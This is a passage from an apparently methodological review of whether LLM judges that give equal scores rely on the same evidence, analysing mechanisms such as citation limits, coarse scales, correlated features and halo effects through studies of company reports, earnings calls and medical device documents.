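3. Separate the comparisons in which the scores matched from those in which they did not. A single average over all texts cannot show whether models that gave equal scores cited different evidence. Use the score and the citations from the same run, and apply the same condition to self-agreement, so that two 4s from different models stand beside two 4s from one model. Report the comparisons with unequal scores as well. Texts on which models agree may simply be the ones with little evidence to choose from, and if citations overlap just as much when the scores differ, the overlap has little to do with the score.

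4. Give score-level and evidence-level agreement together, each with an interval. To calculate the intervals, resample whole texts, since passages within one text are not independent. If several texts come from the same company or website, resample the companies or websites instead, as Nakayashiki and Watanabe did. If a model matched the reasons, include the uncertainty in its error rates.

A result might then read: "The models gave the same score in 64% of comparisons (weighted kappa 0.58, interval 0.49 to 0.66). Where scores matched, the chance-corrected agreement between their citations was 0.35 (0.28 to 0.42), compared with 0.70 and 0.66 between repeated runs of each model." From these invented numbers, a reader could tell that the models often reach the same score from different passages, and that random variation between runs does not explain the difference.

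## Why equal scores can rest on different evidence

When two models give the same score but cite different passages, at least eight mechanisms could be responsible. Redundant text and limits on citations are usually harmless, because the models may have read the text in the same way even though their citations differ. Correlated features and different definitions are more worrying, because if either is responsible, the scores should diverge on other kinds of text. The other four can be harmless or worrying. The table applies all eight to the invented company report, which models A and B both scored 4.

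| Mechanism | What happened with the company report | Scores on new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant text | The 2050 target appears twice, and each model cites one copy | Should keep matching |
| Limit on citations | Both models find the same twelve passages relevant but may cite only five | Should keep matching |
| Lost information | Each model finds four of five criteria met, but not the same four | Will match only by luck |
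| Coarse scale | On a finer scale A would have given 3.6 and B 4.4 | May differ where quality varies more |
| Averaging | The models disagree about single passages, but the differences cancel out | Will differ more on short texts |
| Correlated features | A responds to dated targets and B to tables of figures, and this report has both | Will diverge where one appears without the other |
| Different definitions | A takes commitment to mean a published target, B to mean money already spent | Will diverge on borderline cases |
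| General impression | Both models form a good overall impression and find supporting passages afterwards | May keep matching, whatever the citations |

### Relevant evidence that goes uncited

Long documents can state the same fact in several places. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) took questions about long PDF files and searched each file for every place that states the fact needed for the answer. In their main sample, 19.5% of the questions had a second location outside the one in the official answer key. In a slightly larger sample, 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports had one, because companies give the same figure in several statements and again in a summary. The true shares are probably higher, because the language model that did the searching missed some copies. When two people checked 15 of the questions it had marked as having no copy, they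 found copies for two.

If a document states a fact in several places, removing one copy should not change a model's answer, but removing every copy should. Yuan and colleagues tested this on questions that models had already answered correctly. When they hid only the official location, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol still correctly answered 94% of the questions that had copies elsewhere, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 86%. When they hid every location they knew of, the figures fell to 53% and 31%. Some of the remaining correct answers may come from copies that the search missed, or from guessing. The samples were small, at 32 questions for one model and 29 for the other. The test cannot show which copy a model read, but the score is the same whichever copy it used.

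Different facts can also each be enough to justify the same decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes an application for public housing in the United States from a family that has too many assets and owns a suitable home. Either fact bars admission. Google's Gemma-4-12B cited only the assets when it explained the refusal. A second model could cite only the home, and both explanations would be true despite having no facts in common. If the family only reduced its assets or only sold the home, it would still be refused.

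Arunkumar gave 20 models the rules, the request and the decision, and asked them to explain the decision. Some requests were refused on several independent grounds. Among explanations of these refusals that gave at least one complete ground, 37% left out another that would have been enough to refuse the request. The share was 79% for the older Gemma-3-12B, while the strongest models rarely left one out. The standard prompt asked for only two to four sentences and did not ask for every ground. When asked for every ground, all the open models with room to improve did better, so some of the omissions came from the prompt rather than from a failure to see the other grounds.

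Asking each model to list every ground for its score helps show whether it left one out because another was enough or because it missed it. If model A lists both grounds when asked and model B still lists only the assets, B may have missed the rule about homes. The two would then probably disagree about a family that owns a home and has few other assets.

A limit on citations can make agreement look poor even if the models agree completely about what is relevant. Suppose A and B both consider the same 12 of the report's 27 passages relevant, but each must cite exactly five and picks them at random from the 12. On average, they will share about 2.1 passages (25/12), and their Jaccard overlap will be 0.28.

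Two runs of model A would overlap by the same 0.28, so low self-agreement is one sign of this mechanism. The mechanism can also occur without it. If A always cites the first five relevant passages and B always cites the five with the most figures, each model will agree perfectly with itself. In both cases, raising the limit to 12 shows whether this mechanism is the cause, because the two lists should then become the same.

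The strictest limit allows only one reason. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) studied the wrong answers that twelve models gave to mathematics problems in eleven languages. Another model checked these answers for evidence of several kinds of failure. Half of the 1,546 wrong answers showed evidence of more than one kind, nearly always "collapse" and "drift". In a collapse, the model identifies a detail that the problem requires, then drops or misuses it. In a drift, early steps are correct and a later one goes wrong.

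Software then checked each answer for the kinds of failure in a fixed order and labeled it with the first that had evidence. Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models when it was checked first, but drift was the most common in eleven of them when drift was checked first. Across all possible orders, collapse's share of failures ranged from 26% to 76%, although the answers and evidence stayed the same. Two judges with identical evidence could therefore report different main reasons because of an arbitrary rule about which one to name.

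### What a single number leaves out

Suppose the score is the number of criteria that a report meets out of five. There is only one way to score 5, but there are five ways to score 4 and ten ways to score 3. If two models each reach a 3 by picking one of the ten ways at random, they will name the same three criteria one time in ten. Six times in ten they will share two criteria, and three times in ten only one. The Jaccard overlaps in these cases are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, so the mean is

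(1 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.46

The models' choices of criteria are unrelated here, though an analyst might read 0.46 as moderate agreement. The same calculation gives 0.20 when both models score 1 and 0.68 when both score 4, so raw overlap will rise with the score even if the models agree on criteria no more often than chance.

Two models can give a report the same total because model A was more generous on one criterion and model B on another, and the differences happened to cancel. Such a match gives little reason to expect another on the next report. To check whether equal totals hide differences like these, the analyst can ask each model for a yes or no on every criterion, and then edit the report so that it no longer meets one of them. If A counted the figures on suppliers and B did not, deleting those figures should lower A's total and leave B's unchanged.

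Right or wrong is about the least detailed score an answer can get, and Beesetty's results show how much it can leave out. Native speakers of the eleven languages checked 179 of the answers. They agreed almost perfectly with the inspector on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.93), but barely more than chance on whether a wrong answer was a collapse (kappa 0.09).

Coarse scales produce matches even when each score is a single judgement rather than a total. Two models that spread their scores evenly and at random will match on a third of texts if the scale has three levels, a fifth if it has five and a ninth if it has nine. Bunching near the top produces even more matches, as in the earlier example of ten company reports that nearly all got a 4.

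In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), two LLM judges rated the seriousness of other models' errors on a nine-level scale, and their linear weighted kappa was only 0.29. The paper attributes this partly to fewer chance matches on a long scale. But kappa already subtracts chance matches, so a likelier explanation is that nine levels reveal differences that three or five would hide. Using a finer scale is therefore also the natural way to test whether equal scores hide such differences. Where that is impractical, the analyst can ask both models to rank the reports they scored equally. If the two rankings are unrelated, the models disagreed about those reports despite giving them equal scores.

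A scale can become coarse without anyone intending it. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* concerns Bayesian models of the mind, which describe thinking and perception as weighing new evidence against prior expectations. Some scientists believe that the brain really performs these calculations, while others treat the models as useful mathematics. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview read quotations from 210 articles and rated how far each one took the first view, from 0 to 100. The scale had seven bands, and within each band the language models could choose the midpoint or one of four other values.

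An early version of the prompt produced more agreement than the final one but was a worse instrument. With the early version, the models chose the midpoint of a band 99% of the time, so the 100-point scale in effect had only seven points. The combined reliability score, which averages two measures of agreement, was 0.81 on quotations set aside for testing. With the final prompt, the models used all the permitted values and the score was 0.76. The earlier prompts had also told the models which band to use by default and roughly how common each band was. Removing these hints lowered agreement by about 0.04, so they may explain most of the difference.

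Averaging helps to explain why the three models in this study agreed much better on whole articles than on single quotations. Each article supplied about 33 quotations, and a rough calculation shows what that many can do. Differences between articles accounted for 32% of the variation in scores. The intraclass correlation for single quotations was 0.80, so about another 48% came from differences between quotations in the same article that the models agreed on, and 20% was disagreement. If the disagreements are random, the correlation between two models' averages over k quotations is

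(0.32 + 0.48/k) / (0.32 + 0.68/k)

This gives 0.80 for one quotation, 0.88 for three and 0.98 for 33. The observed correlations, 0.96 to 0.97, are slightly below 0.98, perhaps because some disagreements run in the same direction throughout an article. The correlations also don't reflect the constant gap between the models. Claude's ratings were 4.6 points lower than GPT-5.1's on average.

The same thing happens with fewer items. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares people's ratings of chatbot behaviour with ratings by LLM judges. On how guarded the replies were, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.60 for single replies and 0.78 for chatbot averages, each taken over about a dozen replies.

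Averaging is harmless for someone who only wants to rank long articles, but it is a problem for a reader who wants to quote the passages behind a rating, because 60% of the articles contained quotations from four or more of the seven bands. Recalculating agreement with fewer quotations per article would test whether averaging is responsible for it. If so, agreement should fall steadily as the number of quotations goes down.

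### Features that travel together

Suppose model A's score depends only on how many dated targets a report contains, and model B's only on how many emissions tables it contains. Across large companies' reports, the two counts correlate at 0.9. If each model's score is proportional to its count, the scores also correlate at 0.9, although the models use no evidence in common. Small companies often announce targets but seldom publish detailed tables, and across their reports the counts correlate at only 0.2. When the models score these reports, the correlation between their scores also falls to 0.2, although the models have not changed.

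The correlation between the scores of A and B falls less when they share some evidence. If A still counts only targets, while B gives equal weight to targets and tables, measured on a common scale, the correlation between their scores is √((1 + r)/2), where r is the correlation between the two features. The correlation between scores then falls only from 0.97 to 0.77.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found an extreme case of this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting values of their final layer and in the order of the training examples. Their accuracy on ordinary test sentences ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

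In ordinary examples, a sentence that reuses another's words often follows from it, so a model can do well by tracking either meaning or shared words. McCoy and colleagues then tested pairs where these two approaches give different answers. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On sentences like these, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. BERT is far weaker than current models, which are unlikely to fail on such simple sentences, but the experiment shows that near-identical scores on familiar material can reveal little about how models reach their answers.

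In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which are closer to LLM judges. A reward model is trained on human preferences to score another model's replies. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models with nearly equal accuracy. On one set of summaries, for example, the medium-sized models averaged 69.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Yet two reward models built on separately trained base models chose different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time.

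Picking the same one out of 16 is a strict test, since several summaries may be almost equally good. But the summaries one reward model rated highest also got clearly lower scores from reward models with a different base, which is stronger evidence of disagreement. When the researchers trained a writer to score highly with one reward model, agreement between reward models fell further. The same could happen with company reports. If companies learn that model A gives higher scores to reports with dated targets, they will add dated targets without adding the tables that raise B's scores, and the correlation between targets and tables that made the two models agree will weaken.

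*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes how one learning task can have many near-optimal solutions with very different properties. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) uses a mathematical check to confirm that several decision-making programs behaved identically in their original setting, although they relied on different input features. Their behaviour diverged when the setting changed.

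To test for correlated features, the analyst needs to find or write texts that separate them, such as one report with many dated targets and no tables, and another with tables and no targets. If A scores the first report higher and B the second, correlated features were probably producing the match. If redundant text was producing it instead, both models should accept either copy of the same fact.

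### Definitions that agree on ordinary cases

Models may also use different definitions of what they are supposed to measure. If A counts published targets as commitment and B counts money already spent, both will give a high score to a company that has published targets and paid for new equipment, but their scores will differ for a company that has done only one of these. The scores alone don't distinguish this from correlated features. Giving both models the same written definition should remove a difference in definitions, but may not stop a model from responding to the wrong feature.

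Beesetty's study includes an experiment of this kind. The inspector, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, was told to count details that a model had "noticed or invented" and then dropped. The native speakers were told to count only details the model had noticed and then dropped, and they also had a worked example. The inspector called 66% of the wrong answers collapses, and the native speakers called 37% of them that.

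Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the native speakers' instructions word for word. On the same 106 answers, its kappa with a second group of native speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64, close to the 0.66 between the two groups of speakers on a slightly larger set of answers. The model's new verdicts had a kappa of only 0.20 with its earlier ones. Because the model was the same throughout, the difference must come from the instructions. But the experiment changed the definition, the example and the answer format together, so it cannot show how much the definition alone contributed.

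The largest disagreements came from two faulty problems. In the English version of one, a man's dogs have "puppies with spots". The official answer counts all 702 puppies as spotted, giving 801 spotted animals out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots, so their text supports only 99 out of 900, or 11%. Of 32 wrong answers to the faulty versions, the inspector labeled 27 as collapses, while the two groups of native speakers labeled 4 and 8. The speakers apparently did not count a detail as dropped if the question never contained it.

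On the problems outside that round, the inspector and the first group of speakers reported similar rates of collapse, 56% and 48%, but even there kappa was only 0.18, so they often chose different answers. A similar overall rate is therefore weak evidence that two judges share a definition.

Differences in interpretation are easiest to see in borderline cases. The Thai bar examiners in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* disagreed on a case that the marking rules did not settle, and Boustanifar and Mansouri's two models disagreed over whether talk of tariffs counts as political risk. In the stance study, alpha was 0.78 for quotations in the two most common bands and 0.16 for those in the three middle ones. Part of that gap arises because the two common bands are far apart on the scale, which makes them easy for models to distinguish, while the middle bands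 are next to each other. But individual quotations also show real differences in interpretation. The three models gave scores of 85, 36 and 81 to a quotation saying that neurons "must represent probability distributions".

Writing the definition down may not be enough when people are among the judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that LLM judges came closest to human raters where the rubric described something visible in the text. Where a level's meaning seemed to depend on the raters' own habits, such as comparing an essay with what language learners usually write, every LLM judge's scores differed from the human raters' in the same direction. The LLM judges could agree with one another in such cases because they all lacked the same unwritten convention. Worked examples, like those in Beesetty's instructions, may convey some of that convention.

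### An impression first, citations afterwards

Finally, a model may form a general impression of a text and find reasons for it later. Psychologists call it the "halo effect" when a general impression influences ratings of separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this effect in 12 LLM judges that scored Brazilian exam essays on five skills. The study used a statistical model to remove the real differences between essays and the overall strictness of each judge, and counted any remaining correlation between the five scores as halo.

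In a follow-up with six of the cheaper judges, Sunkavalli asked for each skill's score in a separate request instead of all five together. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, which suggests that the judges had not relied on separate evidence for each skill when they scored all five together. People show halo too. On two sets of English essays, no LLM judge had more halo than the more affected of two trained human raters.

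A model's ratings can be highly correlated even if no overall impression shaped them. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analyses 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o and finds that its ratings for correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on a single underlying factor. That factor might be a halo, in which an overall impression influences every rating, but correct replies may also tend to be complete and well written. Requesting each rating separately helps to distinguish the two explanations, because a halo should then shrink, while correlations that come from the texts should remain.

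Another check is how well a judge's scores on individual criteria predict its overall score. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that the criteria scores explained 74% of the variation in overall scores for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The remaining 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B could reflect a general impression or random variation.

Citations that a model produces after choosing a score need their own tests. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that when researchers changed a label attached to a text, LLM judges often changed their explanations to fit the new label. If two models form similar judgments of a text and then select supporting evidence separately, their citations may differ widely even though their scores match.

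The scores may match when both are wrong. Two models that respond to confident, polished writing will both give a 4 to a polished report that makes no real commitments, and their different citations will make the agreement look more independent than it is. To test for this, the analyst can rewrite the report in clumsy prose without changing any date, target or figure. If the scores reflect an overall impression of the writing, they will fall on every criterion, even whether the report gives a target date.

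## Company reports and earnings calls scored by several models

Few studies of real documents record both several models' scores and the evidence the models give for them. Two from 2026 do, both on company disclosures. Kokubu's models listed the numbered passages behind each score, so a reader can compare their evidence directly. Boustanifar and Mansouri's study covers far more texts, but its models wrote short justifications instead, so its comparison is limited to the wording of those justifications.

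### Ten firms, four models and three scales

Kokubu wanted to know whether it is worth paying for a model that reasons at length before scoring a sustainability disclosure. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran at its full reasoning setting, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4 Pro ran without extended reasoning. For each firm, all four received the same 20 to 30 passages from annual reports, climate supplements and sustainability reports. The models scored each firm from 1 to 5 on three scales: how explicit its targets for cutting emissions are, how well it tracks its progress, and how closely it follows outside frameworks for climate reporting.

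The models gave similar scores. GPT-5.5 matched another model exactly in 64% of 90 comparisons, and the gap reached two points in only two. On average, it differed from Gemini by 0.27 points, from Claude by 0.37 and from DeepSeek by 0.50. DeepSeek tended to score about 0.4 points higher than the other models.

Weighted kappa, which subtracts chance matches, was 0.65 for outside frameworks but only 0.36 for targets and 0.30 for progress tracking. Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, varied little, from 0.66 to 0.73. The scores cluster near the top of the scale, averaging 4.35, so chance alone would produce many matches. DeepSeek's higher scores also lower kappa without affecting the ranking. Kokubu also suggests that some scales leave more room for interpretation, whereas a report either names an outside framework or does not. With ten firms per scale, though, a few different scores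 could change the order of the three kappas.

The lists of cited passages had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.61. In the table, dispersion is the standard deviation of the four models' scores, averaged over the three scales, so a lower value means closer agreement.

| Firm | Consensus score | Dispersion of scores | Jaccard overlap of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven & i | 3.83 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
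| Toyota | 5.00 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Recruit | 4.83 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Nippon Steel | 3.83 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Mitsubishi UFJ | 4.17 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| ENEOS | 4.67 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Mitsubishi Chemical | 4.33 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| NTT | 4.67 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Sony | 4.83 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| TEPCO | 3.33 | 0.33 | 0.92 |

Toyota has the highest consensus score and ties with ENEOS for the lowest dispersion, but its overlap is the second lowest of the ten companies. Kokubu nevertheless credits Toyota with "near-unanimous evidence across all three axes". The models were nearly unanimous on Toyota's score, but the overlap figure does not indicate that they agreed on the evidence for it.

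Toyota's figures are inconsistent with the paper's definitions. The paper defines the consensus as a mean, so a consensus of 5.00 would require twelve scores of 5 and a dispersion of zero. The figures for all ten firms fit if the consensus uses the median of the four scores on each scale and the dispersion uses the sample standard deviation. In that case, Toyota received eleven 5s and one 4. TEPCO's dispersion of 0.33 would mean that two of its twelve scores each differed by one point from the other scores on the same scale, or that one score differed by two points. The models therefore agreed only slightly less on TEPCO's scores than on Toyota's, but their citations for TEPCO overlapped almost twice as much.

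Four firms have nearly the same dispersion, between 0.17 and 0.19, but their overlaps range from 0.48 to 0.72. Across all ten firms, the correlation between dispersion and overlap is about −0.20. It should be strongly negative if close scores went with shared evidence. Ten firms are too few to rule out a strong negative correlation (the 95% interval is roughly −0.74 to 0.49), but nothing in the table supports treating agreement on scores as a substitute for agreement on evidence.

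One possible explanation for Toyota and TEPCO is that thorough disclosures give the models more good passages to choose from than thin ones do. But this explanation depends heavily on TEPCO, because the correlation between consensus score and overlap is −0.35 with TEPCO in the table and +0.34 without it.

Kokubu recommends sending a firm to a human reviewer when its dispersion exceeds 0.6. That rule selects Seven & i, Nippon Steel and Mitsubishi Chemical, whose average overlap is 0.53, compared with 0.64 for the other seven. So the rule may catch some disagreement about evidence, but it misses Toyota and Recruit, which have two of the three lowest overlaps.

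The study's main conclusion, that extended reasoning adds little to this kind of scoring, is also based only on scores. Kokubu gives the overlap for each firm but not for each pair of models, so GPT-5.5 could have cited better or worse evidence than the others without changing that conclusion.

### What an overlap of 0.61 could mean

Jaccard compares two lists, and the paper does not explain how its figure of 0.61 combines four. It could be the average over the six pairs of models, or the number of passages that all four models cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites. The two methods can give very different results. If there are four passages and each model leaves out a different one, every pair of models shares two of the four, so the pairwise average is 0.50. But no passage appears on all four lists, so the four-way figure is 0. A four-way figure of 0.61 would be impressive,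 while a pairwise average of 0.61 would mean that two lists of equal length typically share about three-quarters of their citations.

The overlap expected by chance also depends on how many passages each model cited, which the paper does not report. Two random lists of 18 from 27 passages overlap by about 0.50 on average. A model is unlikely to have cited 18 passages for one score, but if Kokubu pooled the lists from the three scales, a model that cited six different passages on each would reach 18. Toyota's overlap would then be no higher than chance. Pooling would also count a passage as shared when one model cited it for targets and another for progress tracking.

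The lists may also have differed in length. DeepSeek's answers contained more than four times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as Claude's, though some of the extra text may have been explanation rather than citations. If DeepSeek did cite many more passages, that alone would lower its overlap with Claude.

### Seven models and 1,946 earnings calls

Boustanifar and Mansouri asked whether researchers can replace one model with another without changing their data. They used managers' answers to analysts in 1,946 earnings calls held by S&P 500 companies in 2024, about 3,900 words per call. They tested seven cheap models of the kind researchers use on large samples, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen 2.5 7B. All seven are far behind today's best models. For most measures, each model returned a score, a confidence level and a justification of one to three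 sentences citing specific wording from the call.

The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52 across the thirteen measures. It was highest for sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the managers sounded, at 0.85, and the least similar pair of models still reached 0.77 on that measure. On average, about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between the calls, and another third came from some models scoring higher than others overall. Neither explained the remaining third.

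They compared justifications by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

| Measure | Rank correlation of scores | Variation due to the calls | Similarity of justifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 74% | 0.69 |
| Political risk | 0.52 | 48% | 0.73 |
| Specificity ratio | 0.23 | 4% | 0.41 |
| Average of all thirteen | 0.52 | 34% | 0.62 |

Boustanifar and Mansouri present sentiment as a case in which models agree on scores but not on reasons. The figures support this less well than they seem to. The correlation between scores is 0.85 and the cosine similarity between reasons is 0.69, but these are on different scales, so the smaller number does not by itself show low agreement. Compared with the other measures, 0.69 is high, above the average of 0.62 and close to the maximum of 0.73.

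Both ends of the range probably reflect what the models had to write. Political risk has the most similar justifications, although its scores agree only moderately. Most calls do not mention political risk, and there are few ways to write that something is absent. The specificity ratio, at the other end, comes from the task in which the models counted names, dates and other specific items. The prompt asked them to list every item they counted, so when the counts differed greatly, the lengths of the justifications did too.

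The comparison is also limited for the corporate-culture scores, because each model wrote one justification for its overall score and five component scores together. Rank correlations for the components ranged from 0.32 for integrity to 0.76 for innovation, and a shared justification cannot be used to explain why they differ.

Similar justifications tended to accompany similar scores. When the researchers compared calls on the same measure, the dispersion of standardised scores, which averaged 0.62, was about 0.07 lower where the similarity of justifications was 0.10 higher. This relationship has the same direction as the correlation of −0.20 in Kokubu's table, and the sample is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. But the relationship is modest. Even with company and text characteristics included, the analysis explains only about a fifth of the variation in disagreement.

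The short justifications also limit how much evidence a model can cite. A call may contain dozens of positive remarks, and one or two sentences can mention only a few. The study also reports a Jaccard overlap that averages between 0.15 and 0.31, depending on the measure. It counts shared words in the justifications rather than shared passages, so it isn't comparable with Kokubu's 0.61.

The models' confidence ratings did not help identify the calls on which they agreed. About 30% of scores came with a confidence of exactly 0.80. When both models in a pair reported at least their usual confidence, the average correlation between their scores fell from 0.52 to 0.48, and under the strictest definition of high confidence it fell to 0.33.

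Ambiguous wording does not seem to explain the disagreement. Analysts and investors did not disagree more after calls on which the models had disagreed, although many things besides the wording of a call affect forecasts and trading. Differences in training data do not seem to explain it either, since models whose training data ended at similar dates agreed no more than others.

The choice of model could change a study's findings. Boustanifar and Mansouri tested whether each model's scores were related to the company's share price around the call. With every model, more positive sentiment went with higher returns. For climate risk, a typical difference in score went with a difference in returns of between −0.4 and +0.2 percentage points, depending on the model, and only Qwen's estimate was statistically significant. A researcher using only Qwen would have reported an effect that the other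 six models did not support.

The average of the seven models' scores ranked calls reliably, by a common standard, on ten of the thirteen measures, but gave reliable score levels on only five. A reliable ranking doesn't show whether the models scored the calls for similar reasons.

### The tariff remarks

GPT-4o-mini scored the Best Buy earnings call 0.75 for political risk and Qwen scored it 0.00, although both mentioned the discussion of tariffs. Boustanifar and Mansouri conclude that the two models had different implicit definitions of political risk.

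The prompt makes that explanation less convincing, because it lists tariffs among its examples of political risk and reserves a score of exactly 0.00 for texts that make no explicit reference to such risks. Qwen mentioned the tariffs and still gave 0.00. It may have used a narrower definition instead of the one in its instructions, but a simpler explanation is that a small model applied the rule badly.

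Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen both gave almost every call 0.00, and the researchers left them out of their analysis of political risk. The study's most striking example therefore involves scores that the researchers considered uninformative. The models other than GPT-4o-mini and Qwen also differed widely on the Best Buy call, scoring it between 0.00 and 0.70.

The two models also may not have relied on the same passage. GPT-4o-mini quoted remarks that "tariffs are very complex" and that higher prices do not help. Qwen named tariffs as one of several topics, alongside supply chains and promotions. They agreed on the topic, which is a looser form of agreement than citing the same numbered passage.

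### A counting task that went wrong

The models agreed poorly on the specificity ratio, which should have been the easiest measure to agree on because the prompt spelled out what to count and how to calculate the result. They disagreed mainly because the calculation required dividing by the total word count. Their totals ranged from about a tenth of the true figure (DeepSeek and Qwen) to more than twice that figure (GPT-4o-mini). The models also barely agreed on which calls were longer, with an average rank correlation of 0.12 between their totals, compared with 0.43 for their counts of specific items.

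When Boustanifar and Mansouri replaced the models' word counts with the true ones, the correlation between the models' ratios rose from 0.23 to 0.47. Much of the apparent disagreement about the texts therefore came from counting errors. The models still disagreed about which words were specific, but a reader who saw only the ratios could not have told the two problems apart.

DeepSeek's stated method for counting words was to divide the number of characters by 4.5. English words average between five and six characters, including spaces, so this method should give totals somewhat too high. DeepSeek's totals were about a tenth of the true count, so either the number of characters was badly wrong or the model did not use the stated method.

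### What newer models changed

The researchers rescored 250 of the calls with two models from September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept the prompts and settings the same and chose three measures.

| Measure | Correlation between the older OpenAI and Google models | Correlation between the newer ones |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Management clarity | 0.68 | 0.73 |
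| Specificity ratio | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The specificity ratio improved most, and on this measure the newer models were both more accurate and more alike. Their word counts were between half the true count and the full count, and their ratios moved closer to those of software that counts the items directly. The correlation with the software rose from 0.44 to 0.65 for Gemini and from 0.52 to 0.57 for OpenAI's model. The remaining word-count errors are easy to avoid, because a program could count the words exactly.

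Clarity has no such correct answer. The newer models agreed with each other slightly more about how clearly managers spoke, but their scores correlated only weakly (0.06 and 0.11) with an established measure that counts evasive phrases. Boustanifar and Mansouri don't report how similar the newer models' justifications were, so the models' scores may have converged without their reasons converging.

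### Differences between models and differences between runs

Neither study measures how much a model's evidence changes when the same model is asked again. Kokubu ran each model once per firm, and Boustanifar and Mansouri give no figure for how similar a model's justifications are from one run to another. Both studies set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero. This reduces variation but does not always remove it.

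Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, measured this variation for cited passages. The test used public documents on blood glucose meters and 70 prompts, each asking whether a device's documents met one requirement. Models answered "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", gave a reason and quoted their evidence. Each model received every prompt five times in one day. Two runs counted as citing the same passage if their quotations overlapped at the same place in the same document. The table shows how many of the 70 prompts produced any change across the five runs for models run on their developers' own services.

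| Model | Verdict changed | Cited passages changed | Wording of the reason changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 11 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 | 42 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 20 | 70 |

Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 prompts and the passages it cited on 23. So it kept its verdict but changed its evidence on at least 12 of the other 59 prompts. One model can therefore show the same pattern as two models that give equal scores for different reasons. This kind of variation could explain part of the low overlap for Toyota.

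On one prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 gave different verdicts when it cited different studies. A study had to include at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each meter. In one run, the model cited precision studies that had used ten meters and answered "Satisfied". In another, it cited different studies in the same document, with five meters and two measurements each, and answered "Not satisfied". In the other three runs, it answered "Cannot determine".

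Suzuki's counts record any change across five runs, not the average overlap between two, so they cannot be subtracted from an overlap of 0.61. Most of the models rejected or ignored a temperature of zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted it but still changed its passages on 11 prompts through Anthropic's service and on only one through Amazon's. Self-agreement therefore depends on how a company runs the model as well as on the model, and a study of citations needs to measure self-agreement under the same conditions as the rest of the study.

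In the table, GPT-6 Astra worded its reason differently on all 70 prompts but changed its passages on only 11. A single altered character counts as a change in wording, but the result still shows that differently worded justifications can rest on the same evidence. Boustanifar and Mansouri's prompts asked for specific wording from the earnings call, so many of the justifications should contain quotations. Finding those quotations in the transcripts would show whether the models had cited the same remarks.

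Without that step, the similarity of 0.69 for sentiment needs a baseline, and the two nearest ones lead to opposite conclusions. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, Siebers and Frantz (2026) had four models answer 44 questions about one research paper, and ran one of them, DeepSeek-V3, eight times. DeepSeek's answers had an average similarity of 0.664 across runs, compared with 0.586 between different models. On questions that asked for an explanation, where the answers are closer to justifications, the figures were 0.551 and 0.474. If the earnings-call models varied this much from run to run, a similarity of 0.69 between them would be about as high as anyone could expect.

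Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, found far less variation. They ran three OpenAI models, including GPT-4o-mini, 50 times on financial texts. Summaries and generated answers had an average similarity above 0.94 across runs. By comparison, a similarity of 0.69 would indicate a substantial difference between models. However, summarising a document is a different task from choosing one or two remarks to justify a score, and the similarity figures depend on the embedding model used to calculate them.

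Rerunning the seven models on a few hundred calls, with the original prompts and embedding model, would give a usable baseline. *The Stability Trap (2026)* takes a similar approach, having four LLM judges evaluate every item between 5 and 30 times and collecting their justifications from each run. The earnings-call study also needs a lower reference point, which it could get by comparing existing justifications from two models for different calls. These will share some content because both describe a company's results in response to the same prompt. A similarity of 0.69 for the same call would show very little agreement about what that call contained if the average for different calls were 0.65, but a good deal if it were 0.30.

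## Moral judgements and student work with the same verdict but different reasons

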